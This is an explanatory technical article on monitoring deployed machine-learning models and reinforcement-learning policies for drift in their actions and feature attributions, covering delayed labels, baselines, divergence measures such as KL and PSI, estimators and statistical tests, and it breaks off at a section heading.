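# Monitoring Learned Policies and Models for Shifts in Actions and Feature Importance

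## What do these monitors watch, and why?

Model monitoring means checking whether a machine-learning model still does its job after release. Developers train a model on past examples and test it on others that they held out of training. The data it receives after release may differ from both sets because customers change, sensors age, and engineers replace parts of the surrounding software. The most direct check is to count the model's errors. When this is impossible or would take too long, a monitor can track the model's behaviour instead. It records how often the model takes each possible action and how much each input contributes to the outputs, compares both with an earlier record, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large.

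### Why errors are hard to count

Counting a model's errors requires the correct answers, called labels, which tend to come late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, until customers report charges they did not make, and can last years in medicine. Banks also validate any change to a live model by hand. With this added delay, six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

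Some labels never arrive. A lender learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have, so it can't use its repayment records to find good applicants it wrongly rejected. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, uses this case to show that even the labels a company does collect are a biased sample.

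Reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, have a similar difficulty. The reward they receive at each step is often an easy-to-measure stand-in for what the designers want. The true reward, such as whether the passenger arrived safely or whether human judges preferred the answer, may be visible only at the end of a journey or in an occasional evaluation.

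A simulation gives an idea of how much late labels can delay an alarm. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, took a model that predicts from a survey of technology workers whether a person has sought mental-health treatment. They simulated similar data and weakened, step by step, the link between treatment and one survey answer (does your mental health interfere with your work?). The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. An alarm set to go off when precision dropped by more than five points did so after about ten days when labels arrived at once, and after about 17 days when they arrived a week late. When labels arrived a month late, it did not go off at all during the simulated period of about five weeks.

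Much remains available in the meantime. The Amazon service that Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022) describe in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* stores the inputs and outputs of a live model, analyses them in hourly batches, and attaches labels by means of an identifier if the owner later supplies them. From the stored inputs and access to the model, it can also compute how much each input mattered. The probabilities behind an output are sometimes harder to get. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 language models, returned them on request. (An endpoint is the address at which a customer's software reaches a model.)

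### States, actions and attributions

In a self-driving car, for example, the state is all the information the system has at one moment, such as the camera image, the car's speed and the distance to the car ahead. The actions are what the car can do next, which here means brake, hold its speed or change lane. A policy is a rule, usually learned, that gives the probability of each action in each state. On an empty road, the policy might give 0.96 to holding speed and 0.02 each to braking and changing lane. Those three numbers are the action distribution in that state. Averaging the action distributions over all the states the car meets in a week gives an overall action distribution, which shows roughly what share of the time the car brakes.

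The same terms apply to a lending model, where the state is the applicant's file and the actions are to approve or decline. Suppose the model gives the average applicant a 0.60 probability of approval and gives one applicant 0.72. A feature attribution is a score for how much one input feature contributed to one prediction. Here income might account for +0.15, existing debt for −0.05 and years in the current job for +0.02, which sum to the difference of 0.12. (Attributions based on Shapley values, a method from game theory, add up this way, but other kinds don't necessarily.) Analysts usually calculate a feature's importance to the whole model by averaging the absolute values of its scores across predictions, so that positive and negative scores do not cancel.

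### Two meanings of "feature drift"

The literature uses the term "feature drift" for two different things. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of monitoring research by Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), uses it for a change in the values of the features, as when applicants report higher incomes than they used to. This is better called input drift. Other writers use the term for a change in how much a feature matters. When the change is in how much a model relies on the feature, it is called attribution drift, which is the main subject of what follows. Nigenda and colleagues define attribution drift as a feature without influence on the predictions gaining influence, or the reverse, and they regard it as a possible early sign of declining quality.

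A model's reliance on a feature should also be distinguished from the feature's relevance to the learning task. *A survey on feature drift adaptation* defines feature drift as features becoming, or ceasing to be, relevant to that task. Dadzie and Porwik, in *Detecting Feature Drift by Monitoring Feature-Rank Stability in Data Streams*, also track relevance, ranking features from each new batch of data without using any deployed model. Reliance and relevance can diverge, with bad consequences. In the simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, the answer about work became much less relevant to treatment, but the model kept using it exactly as before.

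Input drift can also cause attribution drift without any change to the model. In a simple linear model, a feature's attribution is its fixed coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If applicants' debts start to vary twice as widely around the same average, the mean absolute attribution of debt doubles. A chart of feature importance therefore depends on both the model and its recent inputs.

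### Four causes of changed behaviour

When a model starts to act differently, people most often suspect that its inputs have changed. Mougan Navarro gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Its developers record the training coughs in silent hospital rooms, but its users cough into their phones with noise in the background.

A fixed policy will show shifted actions for this reason alone. Write d(s) for the share of time the system spends in state s, and π(a|s) for the probability the policy gives to action a in that state. The overall share of action a is then

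p(a) = Σ d(s) × π(a|s), summed over all states s.

Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.02 on a clear road and 0.40 with a pedestrian nearby. If pedestrians are nearby 5% of the time, braking makes up 3.9% of its actions. In a busier district where pedestrians are nearby 20% of the time, braking makes up 9.6%, even though the policy π has not changed.

Solozobov produced the same effect with real card transactions. He trained a simple fraud model on one month of data, froze it, and added increasing noise to three of its input features in the next five months' data. In the last month, a signal based on the model's scores, where 1 means no shift, was 0.31, compared with 0.77 without noise. F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.142 to 0.123. The experiment is better evidence that outputs shift with inputs than that such shifts do little harm, because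 the model was deliberately crude and had little accuracy to lose.

Shifts can also come from changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Owners retrain models, fine-tune them on narrower material or edit them directly, and *Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes ways to measure how much the model's reliance on each feature then changes. Customers who rent a model may not hear of such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that providers may modify a model to resist newly found jailbreaks, prompts that defeat its safeguards, even though a fixed version name leads customers to expect the same model.

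The software that serves a model can change its outputs even when the weights stay the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that an endpoint can look "healthy" by the usual measures of uptime and speed while its operator changes the inference engine, hardware or numerical precision. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes serving bugs that degraded Claude's responses in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The company's own evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude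 often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Changes to the settings around the model can have the same effect. In spring 2026 users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The causes included a changed default for how much the model reasons and an added instruction to be brief. The model's weights were not affected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

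Finally, the relation between inputs and correct answers can change, which is called concept drift. Nigenda and colleagues give an example from lending. When mortgage rates fall, monthly payments fall too, so the same income supports a larger loan. A model trained when rates were higher keeps rejecting applicants who have become good risks.

Concept drift can be hard to detect because a fixed model computes its outputs only from inputs and weights. If the inputs stay the same and only the correct answers change, accuracy can collapse while the action distribution and attributions remain unchanged. In another of his scenarios, Solozobov left every input alone and relabelled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate. F1 in the fifth month fell to 0.008, against 0.142 with the true labels, and every label-free signal was identical to its value in the undisturbed data. The signals had to match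 because he changed only the labels, so the test doesn't show how often drift occurs without any change in the inputs in practice.

The simulation by Lafrance and colleagues is less extreme and closer to what a monitor would face in practice. They ran three kinds of input monitor over the survey data as the model deteriorated. A standard statistical test on the features that mattered most to the model detected nothing, and neither did a check on how the features vary together. A third monitor, which tracked the largest shift in any of the 22 features, went off at 14 of 21 steps. But it was already going off when the link was only 5% weaker, and its alarms were unrelated to the size of the drift, so an operator would soon have learned to ignore it.

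Concept drift often occurs alongside other changes. When Solozobov disturbed inputs and labels together, his monitoring score differed from the score on undisturbed data in all five months, but only the disturbed inputs could have caused the difference. Once a system is retrained on new labels, its weights also reflect the new relation between inputs and labels, which can then change its actions and attributions.

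An engineer cannot tell from an alarm alone what caused it. Leest and colleagues imagine a model that predicts which customers will leave an online shop, and an alert that page visits by younger users have dropped. The cause could be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which would be harmless. It could be a competitor's sale that has really changed how young customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the format of the data, making the figures wrong. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that confusing such causes costs money, because retraining may be unavoidable when the relation between inputs and answers has changed but does nothing for a defective sensor.

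### What to compare with

Every monitor needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines which changes it can detect. Training data is the natural candidate, since the model's test results come from similar data. Nigenda and colleagues use it to monitor attributions, comparing how features rank by importance in training and in live use. But training data becomes outdated. In Solozobov's transaction data, with no disturbance added, the signal for input features fell from 0.95 in the first month after training to 0.77 in the fifth.

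A rolling window, such as the past four weeks, updates as the world changes, so it raises fewer alarms when only the world has changed. Another baseline is a trusted policy, such as the version that passed its safety tests. If engineers run it beside the current version on the same states, d(s) is equal for both, so any remaining gap must come from the weights or the serving software. This comparison doesn't measure either version's accuracy, so it too misses concept drift. The shortest baseline is the same policy a moment earlier. When a robot plans its next few movements and then plans again a fraction of a second later, the two plans should mostly agree, and a sudden disagreement may mean trouble. This comparison is quick but can't detect changes that happen over months.

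The choice of baseline matters most when change is slow. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, warn that gradual shifts often lead to significant losses of accuracy that go unnoticed. Suppose a lending model approves 60% of applicants at launch, the share falls by one percentage point a week, and an alarm goes off when the gap exceeds five points. If the monitor compares each week with the week before, the gap is always one point, so the alarm never goes off, even after 20 weeks, when the model approves only 40% of applicants. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because with 1,000 decisions a week, chance alone moves the weekly difference by about two points.

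If the baseline is the launch week, the same alarm sounds in week six. A rolling average is an intermediate case. If the share falls by r points a week and the baseline is the mean of the previous k weeks, the gap levels off at r(k + 1)/2. At one point a week, a four-week window gives a constant gap of 2.5 points, and the window would have to span at least ten weeks for the gap to cross the five-point line.

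Dadzie and Porwik compromise by keeping the baseline fixed until an alarm, then updating it to the present. In principle, this lets a slow change accumulate until it is detectable. In their tests on artificial data, the method caught 80 to 85% of abrupt changes but only 20 to 30% of gradual ones, while ADWIN, a detector that tracks the model's errors and so needs labels, caught 90% of both. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which accepted only alarms near the midpoint of a transition, but holding the baseline fixed between alarms is evidently not enough by itself to catch gradual changes reliably.

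Keeping two baselines is more robust: a short rolling window to detect sudden shifts and a fixed anchor to detect slow ones. The anchor will also pick up every legitimate change since launch, so someone has to reset it deliberately, for instance after the lender has knowingly tightened its rules. Resetting it on a schedule would make it another rolling window, which can miss slow shifts.

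## How is distance between action distributions measured?

After choosing a baseline, an engineer needs to measure how far current behaviour has moved from it. Suppose a lender's model used to approve 70% of applications, refer 20% to a human underwriter and decline 10%. It now approves 60%, refers 25% and declines 15%. The old shares are q = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the new shares are p = (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). Seven formulas for the distance between two such distributions are common in monitoring. They give very different numbers for the same shift, partly because their scales differ and partly because they respond to different kinds of change.

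| Measure | Result for the lender | Largest possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 1 |
| KL(new‖old) | 0.024 nats | infinite |
| KL(old‖new) | 0.023 nats | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0058 nats | 0.693 nats |
| Hellinger distance | 0.108 | 1.414 |
| Population stability index | 0.047 | infinite |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.15 | 2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (Gaussian kernel, width 1) | 0.114 | 1.40 |

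The last two rows treat approve, refer and decline as three points in a row, one step apart.

### Comparing probabilities action by action

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)| = ½ (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10.

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, give it a concrete meaning. It is the smallest possible probability that a draw from p and a draw from q differ, however one pairs the draws. If the same applicants applied again, at least one in ten would get a different decision. (Some authors leave out the half, so published values can be twice as large.)

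Total variation weights all percentage-point changes equally. An action whose share rises from 0.1% to 1% adds as much to the distance as one whose share rises from 50% to 50.9%, although the first has become ten times as common and may be the one a safety engineer most wants to know about.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence works with ratios instead:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The lender's three terms are −0.092, +0.056 and +0.061, which sum to 0.024. On average, each new decision raises the log-odds that the decisions come from p rather than q by this amount, so it takes about 190 decisions to raise the odds by a factor of 100. Because KL depends on probability ratios, it reacts strongly to changes in rare actions. For a policy with two actions, raising one action's probability from 0.1% to 1% gives 0.014 nats. The same increase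 of 0.9 percentage points from 50% gives 0.00016 nats, nearly ninety times less.

The order of the two arguments matters. KL(new‖old) is large when the new policy takes actions the old one rarely took, and KL(old‖new) is large when the new policy has stopped taking actions the old one often took. The two values are close for the lender but can differ widely in general, so anyone reporting a KL figure should give the direction. Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually penalise KL(new‖old), the divergence of the model in training from a fixed reference model. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) call this the "reverse" KL in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

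Another problem with KL is that it becomes infinite when an action has zero probability under the second distribution but not the first. Suppose the old model never requested a guarantor, and the new one requests one from 1% of applicants, all of whom the old model would have approved. KL(new‖old) is then infinite, even if the request is harmless, while KL(old‖new) is about 0.01 nats and total variation is 0.01. Neural-network policies seldom give an action a probability of exactly zero. Zeros come mostly from probabilities estimated from counts, when an action hasn't occurred yet, and from software that removes unlikely actions before sampling.

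The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The average is positive wherever either distribution is, so the result never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats. The guarantor example gives 0.0035. The Hellinger distance also stays finite, because it compares square roots:

H(p, q) = √ Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))².

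Like total variation, it is symmetric, but it gives rare actions more weight. Unlike KL, it stays finite when one policy gives zero probability to an action the other takes. Its drawback is that all pairs of policies with no action in common get the same maximum score, whether their steering angles differ by one degree or ninety.

### The population stability index and its rule of thumb

Banks mostly use the population stability index, or PSI. It adds the KL divergences in both directions, which simplifies to

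PSI = Σ (p(a) − q(a)) × log(p(a)/q(a)).

For the lender, the three terms are 0.0154, 0.0112 and 0.0203, which add up to 0.047. By convention, a value below 0.1 means the population is stable, so the lender would do nothing, even though the model now declines 50% more people than it used to.

For small shifts, PSI carries almost the same information as the other ratio-based measures. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, notes that a broad family of divergences, including KL, has the same shape when the two distributions are close. The lender's figures nearly match after scaling: PSI is 0.047, twice the KL divergence is 0.048, and four times the squared Hellinger distance and eight times the Jensen–Shannon divergence are both 0.047. Plotting all of them on a dashboard therefore repeats the same signal. Zhang (2026), in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, logged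 several related diagnostics while training language models and, for the same reason, did not count their agreement as independent confirmation.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the PSI's name and limits to a 1994 work by Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 called for no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 called for investigation, and anything higher might mean rebuilding the model. The upper limit of 0.2 appears to be a later variant. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, classes values from 0.1 to 0.2 as "some minor change" and higher values as significant. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* uses the same two limits with stronger labels, "moderately different" at 0.1 and "severely different" at 0.2.

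Neither version has a statistical derivation. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that practitioners apply the benchmarks without considering the rates of false alarms or missed shifts, which depend on the amount of data. If nothing has changed and the baseline shares are fixed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of recent cases and B the number of categories. With three categories, PSI exceeds 5.99/n by chance about 5% of the time. This threshold is 0.060 for 100 decisions and 0.006 for 1,000. The lender's PSI of 0.047 would therefore be unremarkable for 100 decisions but almost impossible by chance for 1,000, although the rule of thumb classifies it the same way in both cases.

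Simulations show that the effect of the PSI limits depends heavily on sample size. Potgieter and colleagues drew samples from an unchanged population with ten equal categories. PSI reached 0.25, Lewis's signal for rebuilding the model, in 24% of samples of 50 cases but in fewer than 1% of samples of 100. They then shifted the population so that its true PSI was 0.1, and with 500 cases the index almost never reached 0.25. They count this as a failure to detect a moderate shift, which is a little harsh, since a precise estimate of 0.1 should stay below 0.25. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, tested sizes closer to those of a real loan book, from 1,000 to a million customers. They simulated a million samples of each size from an unchanged population, and none crossed even the 0.1 limit. With 100,000 customers, a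 conventional 5% test would signal a shift at a PSI of about 0.00017, some 600 times lower than that limit.

In a large portfolio, then, the limits set a tolerance for the size of a change and do not test for statistical significance. A tolerance is sensible because a bank with a million customers can detect shifts far too small to matter. But nobody derived 0.1 from the harm a shift of that size does. Minitab sensibly advises users to adjust the limits according to how well they match the model's performance. It also suggests larger limits because PSI "tends to increase as sample sizes increase". With a fixed set of categories, however, PSI tends to fall as samples grow, because the part due to chance averages (B − 1)/n.

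PSI also depends on how the analyst defines the categories. Du Pisanie and Visagie give an example with ten risk categories that each held 10% of customers and now hold 5% and 15% alternately. The PSI is 0.275, high enough to reject the model. If the bank had merged neighbouring pairs into five categories, each would still hold 20% and the PSI would be 0. Merging categories can never raise PSI or KL, so coarse categories can hide shifts. Very fine categories contain few cases each, which makes the estimate noisy.

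An empty category creates a worse problem. If the lender's model stopped declining anyone and approved those applicants instead, the shares would be 0.80, 0.20 and 0, and the index would be infinite. The result then depends on how programmers handle the zero. Potgieter and colleagues' formula leaves out any category that is empty in the recent data, and the remaining terms come to 0.013, which would be classed as stable. Replacing the zero with 0.0001 gives 0.70, and replacing it with 0.000001 gives 1.16. A monitor should have a separate alarm for actions that appear or vanish.

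### When some actions are closer than others

PSI and the other measures so far ignore how similar actions are to one another. Folpmers (2021), in *probability of default pros and cons of the population stability index*, criticizes PSI in banking for a similar reason: it ignores how risky each bucket is. If ten buckets each hold 10% of customers, and one then falls to 5% while another rises to 15%, PSI is 0.055 whether the customers moved to the next bucket or from the safest to the riskiest.

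The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is the smallest total movement that turns the old shares into the new ones, where each movement counts as the share moved multiplied by how far it moves. For the lender, 0.05 moves one step, from approve to refer, and 0.05 moves two steps, from approve to decline, so the distance is 0.15. If the whole 0.10 had moved to refer, the distance would be 0.10, and if it had all moved to decline, 0.20. Total variation is 0.10 in all three cases. For actions on a numerical scale, the Wasserstein distance equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves.

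The Wasserstein distance depends on a scale that someone has to choose. They must decide, for example, that declining is twice as far from approval as referral is. For actions without a natural order, such as the words a language model can choose, there may be no good scale. The distance is also in the units of the action, so a limit set for steering angles can't be applied to braking force. Rare extremes can also dominate it. Gibbs and Su cite a distribution that puts probability 1/n on the value n and the rest on zero. As n grows, the probability of a non-zero value approaches zero, but the Wasserstein distance from a constant zero stays at 1. One faulty value of 1,000 among a thousand commands therefore counts as much as moving every command by one unit.

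Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, replaces the distance between actions with a similarity score, called a kernel. If x and x′ are independent draws from the new policy, y and y′ are draws from the old one and k is the kernel, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)].

The formula compares how similar actions are within each policy with how similar they are between the two policies. It needs only samples, without bins or probabilities, so it suits actions made of many numbers, such as the commands to all the joints of a robot arm. The usual kernel is the Gaussian, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), where the width γ sets how far apart two actions must be to count as different. According to *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020), MMD is a true metric when the kernel is "characteristic", as the Gaussian is. It is then zero only if the distributions are identical.

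With finite data, the width determines which differences an analyst can detect. The lender's shift gives an MMD of 0.114 at γ = 1 and 0.021 at γ = 10. The usual choice of width is the median distance between all pairs of observations. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call this choice safe in many circumstances but poorly understood in theory. According to *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016), it fails when the difference is on a different scale from the overall variation. Suppose a car's steering commands range over 60 degrees and a new version adds a tremor of half a degree. The median rule gives a width of nearly 20 degrees, which is too large to detect the tremor. The rule can also break down when there are only a few discrete actions. At the lender's old shares, 54% of all pairs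 of decisions agree, so the median distance is zero and the Gaussian formula is undefined. Tests based on MMD also lose power as the number of dimensions grows, a problem examined in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014).

### Averages that hide a reversal

All seven measures can be zero for a policy that has turned upside down. Suppose a car meets two states equally often, a pedestrian ahead and a clear road. The old policy brakes with probability 0.9 for the pedestrian and 0.1 on the clear road. The new policy does the opposite. Overall, each brakes half the time, so every distance between the two overall action distributions is exactly 0. Within each state, the KL divergence is

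0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) = 0.8 × log 9 ≈ 1.76 nats,

more than seventy times the lender's figure.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in lending, where two customer attributes shift at once, one raising the predicted risk of default and the other lowering it. An analyst who watches only the average prediction will wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

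Averaging can also make an unchanged policy look as if it has shifted. The car's braking rose from 3.9% to 9.6% of its actions in a busier district, though its policy stayed the same. The KL divergence between its two overall action distributions is 0.031 nats, larger than the lender's 0.024.

One identity explains both cases. With d(s) again the share of time spent in state s, the divergence between old and new records of state and action together splits into two parts:

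KL(d_new‖d_old) + Σ d_new(s) × KL(π_new(·|s)‖π_old(·|s)).

The left-hand term measures the change in the states and the right-hand term the change in the policy. The divergence between overall action shares can be anywhere from zero to the sum of these terms, and it can't show which term is responsible.

Testing whether the policy itself has changed requires running both versions on the same states. For estimating how many cases the underwriters will have to handle next week, the overall share of each action is the right measure, whatever caused it to change. A lender that has kept the old version of its model can easily make the matched comparison by running both versions on last month's applications and comparing the outputs. If the old version is gone, comparing action shares within groups of similar applicants recovers part of the information.

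Choosing states is harder when a policy acts repeatedly, because each action affects which states come next. A car that no longer brakes for pedestrians soon reaches situations that the old car never met, so the old car's logs would leave them out. The formula above takes its states from the new policy's experience and compares the new policy's actions with what the old policy would have done there. This also suits cases where the old policy is a trusted reference, as in the task that *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) proposes for detecting faulty agents.

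Even a matched comparison is averaged over states, which can hide a severe change in a few of them. If the reversal affects one state in a hundred and the policy is otherwise unchanged, the mean divergence is 0.018 nats, less than the lender's. It helps to record the largest values, or a high percentile, alongside the mean.

### Estimating divergence from logs

If a policy outputs the probability of every action, an engineer can calculate the divergence exactly in each logged state. Often the log holds only the action taken and its probability. The engineer can then run the old policy on the same state to get its probability for that action, and calculate log π_new(a|s) − log π_old(a|s). The average of this difference over actions sampled from the new policy is an unbiased estimate of KL(new‖old). The training library verl, which Zhang used, logs such an average at every step to check that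 the copy of a model that generates text still matches the copy being trained.

The estimate is noisy. For the lender, an approval contributes −0.154, a referral +0.223 and a decline +0.405. These contributions have a mean of 0.024 and a standard deviation of 0.225, more than nine times as large. With batches of 100 decisions, about one estimate in seven is negative, although the true divergence cannot be. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 8,700 decisions.

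Schulman's remedy needs no extra data. Let r = π_old(a|s)/π_new(a|s), so that the plain estimate, which he calls k1, is −log r. Under the new policy r averages exactly 1, so adding r − 1 leaves the mean unchanged. It also tends to be low when −log r is high, and so cancels much of the noise. The resulting estimator is

k3 = (r − 1) − log r,

which is never negative. For the lender, the three possible contributions become 0.013, 0.023 and 0.072. Their mean is still 0.024, but the standard deviation falls to 0.021, and about 75 decisions give the precision that took 8,700 before. Another option, k2 = ½(log r)², is also quiet but slightly biased. It averages 0.0257 for the lender, and in Schulman's example of two bell curves one standard deviation apart it is 25% too high.

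Schulman concluded from tests on such curves that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2. It also beat k1, but its advantage shrank as the distributions moved apart. k1's standard deviation was about 14 times that of k3 at a true divergence of 0.005 and about 1.2 times at 0.5. In the braking example, the two are nearly equal, at 1.35 for k3 and 1.32 for k1. When the distributions are even further apart, k3 can fail badly. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the original. The true divergence was 6.76 nats. With one sampled text per prompt, the plain log-ratio (k1) had a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The fine-tuned model occasionally wrote a negative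 review to which the original model assigned a fairly high probability, and this made r enormous. k3 is therefore suited to catching shifts early, while they are small, but is a poor measure of large ones.

The actions must also come from the right policy. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 applied to text from any other source still yields a non-negative divergence, but it no longer estimates KL in either direction. Before a release, the only logs come from the old version, so an engineer can estimate KL(old‖new) directly. To estimate KL(new‖old), the engineer must weight each logged action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and a few actions with very large weights may dominate the result.

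### Sequences, continuous actions and small samples

A language model acts once per token, a word or piece of a word, and its state is the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities. The divergence between two models over whole answers is therefore the expected sum of their divergences at each token, along text generated by the new model. The usual code, given in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, generates text, scores it under both models, sums each model's log-probabilities and subtracts one sum from the other. Amini and colleagues improve on this by computing the exact divergence over all possible next tokens at each step, which reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11 in the film-review experiment.

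Because the divergence adds up across tokens, a value is hard to interpret unless it is labeled as per token or per answer. A gap of 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens, and a model that writes longer answers will have a larger total even if its divergence per token is the same. Dividing by length removes that effect but makes a large change at a single token look small. If two models differ by 1.76 nats at the one token that determines whether they refuse a request, and agree everywhere else, the average over 1,000 tokens is 0.0018 nats. Total variation does not add up in this way because it cannot exceed 1.

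For continuous actions, probability densities replace probabilities. Many robot and driving policies draw each action from a normal distribution. When the old and new distributions have the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is (μ_new − μ_old)²/(2σ²), where μ is the mean action. If a car's mean acceleration shifts by 0.1 m/s² and σ is 1 m/s², the divergence is 0.005 nats. If σ is 0.1 m/s², the same shift gives 0.5 nats, and the divergence goes to infinity as σ approaches zero, where the policy always gives the same response to a given situation. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 m/s² in all these cases, so it is the better choice for policies that hardly vary their actions.

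Another option is to round continuous actions. In their traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's action, an acceleration, to multiples of a fixed step to vary how finely the agent could act. A monitor can also use rounding to sort accelerations into countable categories, but its designer has to choose the bins.

Estimating a distance from counts also biases it upwards. Two samples from an unchanged policy rarely have exactly equal shares, and because a distance can't be negative, these chance differences don't cancel out. When the lender compares two batches of 100 decisions and nothing has changed, PSI averages about (B − 1)(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.04, nearly as much as the 0.047 from the real shift. Total variation averages about 0.065.

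Splitting the data by state makes this worse. Suppose the lender sorts 1,000 recent decisions into 50 groups of similar applicants, to avoid missing a reversal, and counts the outcomes in each. Even if the baseline is known exactly and nothing has changed, the KL divergence will average about 0.05 nats, twice the figure for the shift in the example. The probabilities that the policies output do not have this bias, which is a good reason to log them. With only counts, the lender has to merge groups, wait for more decisions, or measure how far apart two samples of baseline data tend to be by chance.

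## When is a difference more than noise?

Two batches of decisions from an unchanged model almost never contain exactly the same share of each decision, so a monitor needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to attribute to chance. The usual rule relies on the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. By convention, a difference is significant if its p-value is below 5%, so a test gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases where nothing has changed.

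### Testing a single batch

The chi-square test suits actions that an engineer can count. If the lender's old shares of 70% approved, 20% referred and 10% declined still hold, 200 new decisions should include about 140 approvals, 40 referrals and 20 declines. At the new shares, the counts are 120, 50 and 30. For each action, the engineer squares the gap between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count:

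χ² = 20²/140 + 10²/40 + 10²/20 = 2.9 + 2.5 + 5.0 = 10.4.

With three actions and no real change, this total exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time and 10.4 about 0.6% of the time, so the shift is significant. The total grows in proportion to the number of decisions and would reach 5.99 at about 116 decisions if the sample matched the new shares exactly. Real samples vary, so a test on 116 decisions would detect the shift only a little more than half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about 190. If the baseline is itself a sample of the same size, the total reaches 5.99 at 258 decisions in each batch.

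For quantities such as steering angles or approval probabilities, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For each of two batches, the engineer plots the share of values at or below every point on the scale. The test statistic, D, is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. With 1,000 values in each batch, D exceeds 0.061 by chance about 5% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. The test handles one quantity at a time, so an engineer who watches 32 quantities can run 32 tests and raise an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.16%. This adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

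Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel-based distance, can compare many numbers at once, but there is no simple formula for how large it gets by chance. A permutation test can estimate this. The engineer calculates the MMD between the two batches, then pools the observations, splits them at random into two batches of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD, repeating the shuffle many times. If nothing has changed, it makes no difference which batch an observation came from, so the real MMD should be similar to the shuffled ones. If 9 of 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. The test works with any distance, but with MMD it is slow for large batches because the kernel compares every pair of observations.

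In a classifier two-sample test, the engineer labels each observation "baseline" or "recent", trains a classifier on half of the data to tell the two apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two batches are the same size and come from the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%. With 1,000 held-out observations, anything above about 53% is significant. The engineer can also see what has changed by looking at the observations that the classifier most confidently labels "recent". Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, warns that the engineer must leave out features that only ever increase with time, such as a running application number, because the classifier can use them to separate any two periods even when nothing else has changed.

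### When trivial shifts become significant

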